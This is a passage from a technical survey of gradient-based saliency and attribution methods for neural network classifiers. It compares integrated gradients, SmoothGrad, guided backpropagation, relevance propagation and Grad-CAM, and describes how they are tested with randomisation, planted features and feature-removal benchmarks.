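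This makes some published maps ambiguous. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline to explain a classifier of diabetic eye disease, and the map gave positive values to the edges of lesions and negative values to their interiors. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. A network that detects dark spots on a lighter retina could produce a similar pattern.

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, lists alternative baselines in use, including blurred copies, random noise, the average training image, and an image in which every pixel has the colour furthest from the original. The last keeps dark objects from disappearing from the map, but the baseline then contains the object's outline. Tan proposes using the input at which the model's class probabilities are most evenly spread. On small artificial tables, where the columns that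 determined the label were known, integrated gradients identified those columns most accurately with baselines near that input. The evidence from handwritten digits is weaker, because there Tan had to compare the maps with a vote among other explanation methods. A model can also be equally undecided about many inputs, as the ball detector is about every uniform image.

Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole score of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

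### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

In deep image classifiers, plain gradient maps look speckled, with bright pixels scattered far from any object. Smilkov and colleagues attributed this to gradients that change sharply with tiny changes in the input. They added noise to a photograph in steps so small that the last image looked the same as the first. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the speckles might be faithful, since the scattered pixels could be central to the network's decision.

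SmoothGrad averages the maps M of n noisy copies of the image:

SG(x) = (1/n)·Σ M(x + ε),

where ε is random noise drawn from a normal distribution. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when the standard deviation of the noise was 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They also capped the brightest 1 per cent of scores, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

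*Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows that if the maps keep their signs, this average is the exact gradient of a different function, the network's average score over noisy copies of the input. If the program takes absolute values before averaging, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed network. This choice can change which feature ranks first. The earlier example x₁·x₂ + 0.1·sin(50·x₃) had slopes of 0.1, 0.9 and 5 at the input (0.9, 0.1, 0). With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, signed averaging leaves the first two slopes unchanged and reduces the third almost to zero, so x₂ ranks first. Averaging absolute values gives 0.12, 0.90 and 3.18, so x₃ still ranks first.

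Smoothing over a small neighbourhood doesn't fix saturation. For 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, noise of 10 per cent raises the average slope from 0.034 to 0.038, and noise of 20 per cent raises it to 0.056. The noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range, such as to values darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these impossible inputs add noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, and puts their proportion as high as 12.6 per cent.

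Noisy gradients also affect methods that estimate contributions. Ancona and colleagues compared the summed attribution scores of random groups of pixels with the change in the class score when those pixels were removed. On a large image classifier, gradient × input, integrated gradients and two propagation methods all poorly predicted whether a contribution was positive or negative. They had done much better on small networks.

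### Guided backpropagation and relevance propagation

Two other families of methods change the backward pass itself. When a program computes a gradient, it sends a signal G from the class score back towards the pixels, and the methods differ in what happens at each ReLU. If z is the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass, the rules are:

- plain gradient: pass G on if z > 0, otherwise pass 0;
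- deconvolution: pass G on if G > 0, otherwise pass 0;
- guided backpropagation: pass G on if both z > 0 and G > 0, otherwise pass 0.

Guided backpropagation gives the sharpest pictures of the three, but it discards negative signals, so the result is generally not the gradient of the class score. Suppose two units both compute ReLU(x), and the class score adds one and subtracts the other. The feature x has no effect on the score, and its plain gradient is 1 − 1 = 0. Guided backpropagation keeps the +1 and drops the −1, so it highlights x.

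A large network has so many paths from each pixel to each class that a visible edge will usually have some positive ones. A guided backpropagation map therefore tends to trace the edges in the photograph, whichever class it is supposed to explain. Nie and colleagues argued in 2018 that the method partly reconstructs the image. This fits a comparison by Smilkov and colleagues, in which guided backpropagation seemed to be the worst of the methods tried at distinguishing two different objects in the same photograph. Replacing the network's parameters with random numbers also has little effect on the method's maps.

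Layer-wise relevance propagation sends back shares of the score instead of slopes. The version that Ancona and colleagues analyse extends the rule given earlier for transformers:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ [xⱼ·wⱼᵢ / (Σₘ xₘ·wₘᵢ + bᵢ ± ε)]·Rᵢ,

where bᵢ is the unit's bias, a constant it adds to its inputs, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In effect, the method multiplies each input by a modified gradient, in which the slope of every nonlinear step becomes the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, this ratio is the same as the slope. Ancona and colleagues therefore prove that relevance propagation is identical to gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs, apart from the effect of ε.

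Relevance propagation can fail when a function saturates, although handling saturation is a common reason for using it. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, it gives x a score of zero, just as the gradient does, and assigns the entire score to a bias. Sundararajan and colleagues nevertheless count it among the methods that address saturation, because it takes one large step instead of an infinitesimal one. It can fail differently with other nonlinear functions, because it replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input. For an input of 0.01, the sigmoid function has a slope of 0.25, but this ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that with such functions the method concentrated its scores on a few features and gave no meaningful map.

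Sundararajan and colleagues make another objection, that relevance propagation can explain two networks differently even though they compute the same function. They compare

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)),

which agree for every input and both equal 1 at (3, 1).

| Method | x₁ and x₂ in f | x₁ and x₂ in g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
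| Relevance propagation, biases get no share | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Relevance propagation, biases get a share | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the objection and presents it as general, but for ReLU networks it applies only to versions that divide the biases' share among the inputs. If each bias keeps its share, as in the formula above, the method is the same as gradient × input and gives both networks the same explanation. However, the features' scores then no longer add up to the class score. In this example they add up to 2, and the remaining −1 belongs to a bias.

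### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Grad-CAM does not go all the way back to the pixels. A convolutional network, the standard design for image classifiers before transformers, turns an image into a stack of feature maps. Each is a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned pattern, such as fur, appears at each position. Let Aₖ(p) be the value of feature map k at position p, and Z the number of positions. Grad-CAM usually takes the maps of the last convolutional layer, gives each one a weight, and adds them up:

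αₖ = (1/Z)·Σₚ ∂S/∂Aₖ(p),

Grad-CAM(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ·Aₖ(p)).

A program then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Averaging the gradient over all positions removes much of the speckle but also removes the information about where the network used each pattern.

Suppose there is one feature map with two positions, and fur appears with strength 1 on the left and 2 on the right. The class score is twice the left value and doesn't depend on the right value. The gradients are therefore 2 and 0, and their average is 1. Grad-CAM multiplies both positions by this average and gets 1 on the left and 2 on the right, so the map is brightest at the position that has no effect on the score.

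HiResCAM leaves out the averaging and multiplies each value by its own gradient:

HiResCAM(p) = Σₖ [∂S/∂Aₖ(p)]·Aₖ(p).

In the example this correctly gives 2 and 0, but the resulting maps are less smooth. HiResCAM is gradient × input applied to the feature maps instead of the pixels, so it can still miss features if the layers above are saturated.

Papers do not always distinguish Grad-CAM from HiResCAM. *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) describes Grad-CAM without its final ReLU as a first-order approximation of the class score around empty feature maps. But that approximation multiplies each value by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does. In the example, its values add up to the true score of 2, while Grad-CAM's add up to 3. Fanale also credits Ancona and colleagues with showing that Grad-CAM is a form of gradient × input, but their analysis excluded Grad-CAM.

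Both methods have the same problem as attention heatmaps in later layers, where each position mixes information from different parts of the image. Enlarging the grid assigns each position's score to the pixels directly underneath, but the information at that position may have come from elsewhere.

### Maps that change when the input encoding changes

A program can store black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, argue that such a choice should not affect an explanation. They trained a network on handwritten digits in one encoding, then made a copy for the other. If every input x becomes x + m, changing the bias b of each unit in the first layer to

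b − w·m

cancels the shift exactly. The two networks have the same weights, gradients and predictions.

Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient × input, relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different ones. The reason can be seen in a linear classifier f = 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is a white pixel (1) and x₂ is a black one (0). Gradient × input attributes 2 to the white pixel and 0 to the black one. In the other encoding, white is 0 and black is −1, so the equivalent classifier is 2x₁ + x₂ + 3 and the attributions become 0 and −1. The class score is 2 in both encodings, but the white pixel's attribution drops from 2 to 0.

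Integrated gradients with a black baseline was unaffected by this shift, because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which moves with the encoding. They then used shifts that varied across the image. One added a checkerboard to every digit, and the checkerboard appeared in the map. They designed another to produce a cat in the gradient × input map, limiting the shift so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient × input, relevance propagation and integrated gradients with either baseline.

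Tan objects that shifting the image but not the zero baseline is unfair. If zero meant black before the shift, the baseline should move to the new value for black. With that correction, Tan got the same map from integrated gradients before and after a uniform shift, but not after a cross-shaped one. The exception is puzzling because the formula uses only the difference x − x̄ and the gradients between the two points. Neither changes if the network cancels the shift and the baseline moves with the image, whatever pattern is added. One possible cause is that a convolutional layer uses the same bias at every position, so it can cancel a uniform shift but not a cross-shaped one.

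The objection works for integrated gradients but not for gradient × input or relevance propagation, which have no baseline to adjust. These two methods always measure from zero, whatever zero represents in the data. Simonyan and colleagues, for instance, trained their network on images centred on zero, so gradient × input would hide pixels of roughly average colour, while black pixels could show up strongly. Passing the test also doesn't prove much about a method, since guided backpropagation passes it.

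### Gradients that change while the probabilities stay the same

The plain gradient has a similar weakness at the other end of the network. Softmax turns logits into probabilities, and the result depends only on the differences between the logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) to every logit fᵢ:

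f̃ᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) + g(x), so ∇f̃ᵢ = ∇fᵢ + ∇g.

Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily. Suppose the logits for "cat" and "dog" are 2x₁ and 0. Adding 10x₂ to both changes the gradient of the "cat" logit from (2, 0) to (2, 10). A saliency map computed from that logit would then rank x₂ first, although x₂ has no influence on the probability of either class.

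*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) carries this out on VGG19, a standard image classifier. The altered network gave the same probabilities as the original, but heatmaps computed from its logits highlighted the upper left corner, largely regardless of the class. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change. Although this network was altered deliberately, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two ordinary training runs could also produce networks with the same probabilities and very different logit gradients. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it would be the same for both networks.

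Using probabilities avoids the problem, but their gradients shrink as the network becomes confident, and a probability can rise because the evidence for another class has weakened. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits for the second reason when they generated images typical of a class. The better choice seems to depend on the method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that Grad-CAM-type methods tended to do better with probabilities and integration methods with logits, while the results of gradient methods fluctuated. A third option is to explain the difference between two logits. The added function g then cancels, the softmax no longer shrinks the gradient at high confidence, and the user has to specify which two classes the map compares.

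Logit gradients often outline the object, which is surprising if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also acts as a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class, so its gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical. They tested this on a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, adding a training term that made this measure match real images more closely. The gradient maps became more structured, but accuracy was 72.2 per cent instead of 78.0. Making the match worse made the maps less structured. If this explanation is right, a clear outline may reflect what members of the class look like rather than which features the network uses to tell that class from the others.

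### When the methods are exact and when they coincide

Each method computes something exactly under some condition, though often not the quantity its users have in mind.

| Method | What it gives exactly | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The effect of a change of any size, per unit | The model is linear |
| Gradient × input | Contributions from a zero baseline | The model is linear |
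| Integrated gradients | The effect of resetting any group of features to the baseline | The model adds up a separate function of each feature |
| SmoothGrad, with signs | The gradient of the smoothed network | Enough noisy copies |
| Guided backpropagation | The plain gradient | No negative signal reaches an active ReLU |
| Relevance propagation, biases get a share | Gradient × input | ReLU is the only nonlinear step, and ε is negligible |
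| HiResCAM | Each position's contribution to the class score | The layers above the feature maps are linear |
| Grad-CAM, before its final ReLU | The HiResCAM map | Each feature map has the same gradient at every position |

The condition for Grad-CAM holds in networks that average each feature map over all positions and then apply a single linear layer. The condition for integrated gradients allows curved functions such as 1 − exp(−5x) but no interactions between features.

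Gradient × input, relevance propagation and integrated gradients from zero agree in ReLU networks without biases, as they do in linear models. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies every unit's output by the same number, so the gradient is constant along the straight line from zero to the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along this line, which leaves it unchanged, so the result equals both gradient × input and relevance propagation. Leave-one-out can still disagree, because removing a single feature moves the input off the line.

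Real networks sometimes come close to these conditions. Ancona and colleagues trained a very shallow network on film reviews, and all the methods they compared gave nearly the same scores, which predicted the effect of removing almost any number of words. They infer that the network treated each word more or less independently of its context. Agreement between methods is informative here if the methods could have disagreed, but sometimes they could not. For example, a developer who finds that gradient × input and relevance propagation highlight the same pixels in a ReLU network has probably run the same calculation twice.

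## Tests with randomised models and planted features

Nobody can list all the features that a trained network relies on, but researchers can design tests where they know part of the answer. They can erase what a network has learned by randomising its weights and check whether its maps change, or plant a feature in the data and check whether the maps highlight it.

### Resetting weights and shuffling labels

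Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two tests of the first kind. The parameter randomisation test has four steps:

1. Compute a trained network's map for an image.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Reset the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

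A variant resets one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

A network's parameters store everything it learned in training. If its saliency map for a photograph of a bird stays the same when random numbers replace those parameters, the map depends only on the photograph and the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers). The map therefore can't show a developer whether the network learned to recognise birds by their beaks, by the branches they sit on, or not at all.

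In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until its accuracy on the shuffled labels exceeded 95 per cent. Such a network has memorised its labels and does no better than chance on new images. If its saliency maps match those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps can't be showing how the images relate to the labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from these two methods hardly changed, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues reset. Training the network on shuffled labels did change the guided backpropagation maps, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. The maps from the methods that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector,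 an image filter that uses no trained network.

A convolutional network with random weights can produce a saliency map that shows the edges in an image. In a network with a single convolutional layer of 3 × 3 filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map.

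For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the results depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the values. The bird's outline remained visible after several resets, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when signs were ignored. With signs, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Multiplying by the input can produce this pattern on its own. If an image with 80 black pixels (0) and 20 white ones (1) is multiplied by two unrelated sets of random gradients, both products are zero at every black pixel. The white pixels therefore fill the top 20 places in both rankings when signs are ignored, and the average rank correlation is 0.98, compared with zero when signs are kept. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the multiplication, and integrated gradients then responded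 to the resets.

### Why a method can fail or pass for the wrong reason

A map can also change little after randomisation because the task is too easy. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit. A trained network should use the digit, and an untrained one may respond to it too, so a faithful method could give both networks similar maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which training should change which part of the image matters.

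In one task, each digit had a rectangle, a circle or nothing added to it. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99 per cent accuracy. In another task, each image consisted of two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only objects from the first group determined the label. In the examples shown, plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network, while the maps for a random network covered both photographs.

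These examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model altogether. On ordinary photographs of a single object, however, its maps still look the same for a trained network and a random one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. One is the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two maps look. For each patch, it includes the factor

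(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within the patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that drew random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they pass.

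The other problem is that resetting the top layers leaves much of the network's computation in place. Binder and colleagues write the partly reset network as

f(x) = g(φ(x)),

where φ is the intact lower part and g the random upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a feature, f can't respond to it either, whatever g does. A faithful map must then score that feature at zero before and after the reset. When Binder and colleagues randomised everything above the twelfth layer of an image classifier, the surface of a lake and an area of grass stayed irrelevant in the relevance propagation maps, while the outline of a fish stayed relevant. In a network with residual connections, the class scores themselves stayed correlated after they reset a layer, because part of the signal bypasses it. A map that changed completely would exaggerate the change in the network. This defence is weaker for a full reset,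 which leaves no learned φ.

Some similarity is legitimate, so a raw correlation is hard to interpret. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* adds two reference points. The upper one is the agreement between maps from two halves of a set of 25 trained output layers, and the lower one is the agreement between maps of two different images from the same class. A method fails if its correlation stays near the upper reference after a reset. The upper reference can be low. In *Signal or noise?* (2026), a study of heart-recording classifiers, the maps of networks trained from different random starting points had a mean correlation of only 0.41 to 0.65 for most methods.

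*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revises the test in two ways. The Smooth version averages maps over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the advantage a method gets from being noisy. The Efficient version resets the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so it needs neither SSIM nor partly reset networks. Neither version deals with Yona and Greenfeld's objection, because in an image of a digit on a black background, the digit is still the only thing to highlight.

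Passing one of these tests never proves that a method is faithful. It is at most a necessary condition, and only on tasks where the relevant features should change. If a faithful method passes, reversing the sign of every score would rank the strongest supporting evidence last. But the correlation between the maps before and after a reset would stay the same, so the reversed method would also pass.

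### Synthetic data and the blame problem

Researchers can test whether a map highlights the right features by generating data in which they know which features determine the label. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) describes several tabular datasets of this kind. In one, each row has ten random columns and the probability of a positive label depends only on x₁·x₂. A network that predicts well should need those two columns, and a good explanation should rank them first. In another, the value of the first column decides whether columns 2 to 5 or columns 6 to 9 determine the label, so the correct explanation differs from row to row.

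CLEVR-XAI, which Arras, Osman and Samek introduced in 2020, applies the idea to images. It consists of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, with questions such as what colour a particular object is. The program that draws a scene also records which pixels belong to the object the question is about, and the benchmark measures how much of a map's total score falls on those pixels.

Tests with planted features are limited because the researcher knows what generated the label but not what the network learned. If a map misses a planted feature, either the map is wrong or the network never used the feature. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem. In one of the datasets he examines, the points form clusters, and some columns count as irrelevant within each cluster. A network trained on this data separated one cluster from its neighbours using a column that counted as irrelevant in that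 cluster. A faithful explanation would highlight that column and score lower as a result.

Redundant features can also cause a planted-feature test to penalise an accurate map. If two columns each determine the label but the network uses only one, a map that highlights only that column is scored as incomplete because both columns count as correct answers.

A network may need a feature that carries no information about the label on its own. Suppose x₁ is the signal plus some interference, and x₂ is the interference alone. The best classifier computes x₁ − x₂, using x₂ to remove the interference. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor. Clark and colleagues follow a definition under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label, so they would count a high score for x₂ as a mistake. But if the explanation is supposed to show what the network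 computes, the high score is correct. Anyone who builds a benchmark with suppressors has to choose between these two standards.

One way to separate an explanation method's errors from the model's is to test the method on a model simple enough to read. In logistic regression, the log-odds of the positive class are a sum of terms wᵢ·xᵢ plus a constant, and each term can serve as the correct score for its feature. Akhavan Rahnama considers this the most reasonable kind of test, because any error must come from the explanation. He concedes that a method that explains logistic regression correctly may still fail on a deep network. The reference scores also assume that importance means contribution relative to a baseline of zero, so a method that measures slopes would score lower because it measures a different quantity.

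### Classifiers of brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Heatmaps of EEG signals are hard to judge by eye, so it is especially useful to test explanation methods on data where the relevant features are known. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) compared twelve explanation methods on simulated recordings in which the classes differed only in the timing of a brain response, the frequency of a rhythm, or the distribution of activity over the scalp. They repeated the comparison with random model weights and with shuffled labels.

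DeepLift was the most accurate at locating the planted features in time and frequency. It is a relative of relevance propagation that compares each unit's value with its value for a baseline input. Relevance propagation and gradient × input were nearly as accurate. The maps from all three methods also changed substantially when the weights or labels were random. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, did worst overall. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM best matched the planted pattern's distribution over the scalp, but Score-CAM's maps stayed much the same after randomisation.

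The plain gradient, the most common method in the surveyed EEG literature, located features fairly well, but its maps changed little when the labels or weights were randomised. In the 2018 tests on images, it was one of the few methods to pass, while gradient × input gave a mixed result. This reversal supports the view that whether a method passes depends on the task.

The results for noisy recordings are harder to interpret, because a map that misses the planted rhythm may correctly reflect that the network did not detect it. At the lowest noise level, the networks classified at least 98 per cent of recordings correctly on every task. At the highest, accuracy on the frequency task was 42 per cent, where guessing would give 25.

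For real recordings, the features a classifier relies on are not known in advance. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, tested explanations of EEG, audio and image classifiers by replacing high- and low-scoring features and comparing the loss of accuracy. For EEG electrodes, integrated gradients looked most faithful when they replaced values with zeros or with interpolations from neighbouring values. A squared version of SmoothGrad ranked first when they used values from an adversarial input, which is altered slightly to increase the network's error. The best method for time points and frequencies also depended on the replacement.

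They also point out a problem specific to waves. If the scores in a map rise and fall ten times a second, taking absolute values turns every trough into a peak, so the map appears to show a rhythm of 20 cycles a second. A reader would then infer twice the frequency that the network used.

### Maps of networks with a known spurious cue

Experiments with deliberate spurious cues test whether the network relies on the cue before anyone looks at a map. This makes it easier to tell whether an unexpected map reflects a fault in the method or what the network actually does. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues used hand radiographs sorted by bone age, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. To measure reliance, they added the same cue to images that the network had assigned to other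 classes and counted how many moved to the cue's class. They called a network spurious if more than 85 per cent moved, and normal if fewer than 10 per cent moved for every cue and class.

An ideal map of a spurious network would highlight only the tag in a tagged image. The table shows how similar the actual maps were to this ideal map, measured by SSIM. The normal networks received the same tagged images but did not rely on the tag, so their maps should not resemble this ideal map.

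| Images and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, spurious network | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, normal network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, spurious network | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, and guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation tests, did so best. But the maps also highlighted the tag when the network did not rely on it. For the dogs, the gradient maps of the normal network were closer to the ideal than those of the spurious one. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

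The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues suggests a cause of these false alarms. The presence of the watermark in a test image explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the importance the maps gave that area, whereas its role in training (informative, uninformative or absent) explained at most 3 per cent. The maps resembled the output of an edge filter and highlighted the watermark less when the encoding gave bright pixels small values instead of large ones.

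The networks trained without watermarks may also have responded to them a little, since their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half the images had watermarks. A saliency map that highlights a watermark is therefore not always entirely wrong, but a developer still can't tell from it whether the network learned to treat the watermark as evidence for a class.

A developer who doesn't suspect a cue may have only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the maps of spurious and normal networks on clean images. For the hand images, with the tag as the cue, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation, so its maps gave little warning. With the other methods it was between 0.35 and 0.39, so the maps differed noticeably. But the clean images did not contain the tag, so the maps could not identify it as the reason for the difference.

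They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants were warned about possible spurious cues. Without a warning, the median rating of the spurious network was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps may have made people more cautious, but a rating of 3 is not a rejection. Among people who saw the maps, the medians were 4 for the normal network and 3 for the spurious one, with or without the warning. The only group to reject the spurious network, with a median of 2, had been warned and saw scores for named concepts, such as stripes, instead of heatmaps.

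Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects that a classifier relies on a visible cue to compute maps for images that contain the cue and for the class it would indicate. Their own check for reliance is more direct and doesn't require a map. A developer who suspects a hospital tag, for example, can paste it onto other radiographs and count how many predictions change.

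## Tests that remove features

Pasting a hospital tag onto radiographs tests one suspected cue. To test a whole map, researchers usually remove features from the input in order of their scores on the map and record how the class score changes. A faithful ranking should put first the features whose removal changes the class score most. As in leave-one-out, the experimenter usually has to replace each removed feature with a baseline.

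### Deletion, insertion and related tests

The deletion test starts with the intact input. A program replaces the top-ranked feature with a baseline value and records the class score, then replaces the second as well, and continues until only baseline values remain. The result is the average height of this curve:

Deletion = (1/d)·Σₖ f(x with the top k features replaced),

where d is the number of features and k runs from 1 to d. A low value is good, because it means that the score collapsed early. The insertion test starts with an input that consists entirely of baseline values and restores the original features from the top of the ranking down:

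Insertion = (1/d)·Σₖ f(x with only the top k features kept).

In the insertion test, a high value is good. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion tests in 2018. They replaced pixels with zeros for deletion and with a blurred copy of the image for insertion.

Halfway through the usual deletion test, the network has only the lower-ranked half of the features, whereas halfway through insertion it has only the upper half. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, state that the areas under the deletion and insertion curves are equivalent if both tests use the same replacement. This holds for their deletion formula, which removes the lowest-ranked features first, but not for the usual test.

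Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020, apply the same idea to text. The explanation is a set R of words, such as the top-ranked 10 per cent, and f is the probability of the predicted class:

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R),

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone).

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues also averaged the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words so that the scores would not depend on a single explanation length.

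All these tests use only the ranking. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, also tests the sizes of the scores:

Infidelity = E[(Σᵢ φᵢ·Iᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²],

where φᵢ is the score of feature i and I is a random change to the input. Infidelity is zero if the scores predict the effect of every change exactly.

Two sets of scores can both be correct for a model and still get opposite rankings from two tests. For the linear model f = 3·x₁ + x₂ at the input (0.1, 2), the slopes are 3 and 1, and the contributions from a zero baseline are 0.3 and 2. The slopes have zero infidelity for any change to the input, but the contributions do not, because infidelity multiplies each score by the size of the change, which is appropriate only for scores per unit. Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features with the baseline and correlates the drop in the class score with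 the sum of the group's scores. With a zero baseline and one feature replaced at a time, the contributions get a correlation of 1 and the slopes get −1.

### Two possible causes of a drop

When an experimenter blacks out part of a photograph and the class score drops, the network may have lost information it needed. It may also be reacting to the black patch itself. Its training photographs contained no such patches, so it wasn't trained to treat them as missing information. A deletion curve doesn't separate these two causes.

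A replacement that looks empty to a person may still carry information for the network. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave a network images made entirely of baseline (replacement) values. If the baseline carried no information, every class would get about the same score, but with most of the baselines they tried, the network confidently predicted one class.

The confound probably explains some odd results in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and Mcmillan, 2025), which compared explanation methods on two image classifiers and two datasets. Integrated gradients had the best deletion score in three of the four combinations and the worst insertion score in all four. For the ResNet50 classifier on a large set of photographs, it scored 0.065 on deletion and 0.154 on insertion, compared with 0.139 and 0.563 for Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients produces speckled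 maps, so removing its top pixels scatters small holes across the picture. These holes may disrupt the network wherever they fall, and the same scattered pixels on an empty background show nothing recognisable. If so, the excellent deletion score reflects the effect of the holes more than the features the network relied on.

### Retraining on the altered images

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) makes the altered images familiar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the following procedure:

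1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels in each image with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat for larger shares.

The test involved training five networks for each method and each share of pixels removed, which takes a lot of computation. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels must have carried information that the remaining pixels couldn't supply.

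One experiment used artificial data with known informative features and a ranking that removed the useless features first. When the classifier was retrained after each removal, its accuracy stayed level until all the useless features, 75 per cent of the total, were gone, and then began to fall. Without retraining, accuracy began to fall earlier, when only useless features had been removed.

On photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. Some methods did better, including two that combine the maps of many noisy copies of each photograph, one by averaging the squares of the maps and the other by taking their variance. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar failure on a set of small photographs. With integrated gradients,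 guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP, accuracy did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed.

These results don't prove that the maps were wrong. A retrained network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, so scattered holes barely reduce its accuracy, while a single large hole can remove a whole beak. Smooth maps therefore have an advantage. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* tested this by blurring its own method's maps. The method had scored slightly below Grad-CAM, and after the blurring it did about as well. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds that ROAR persistently favours blurry maps.

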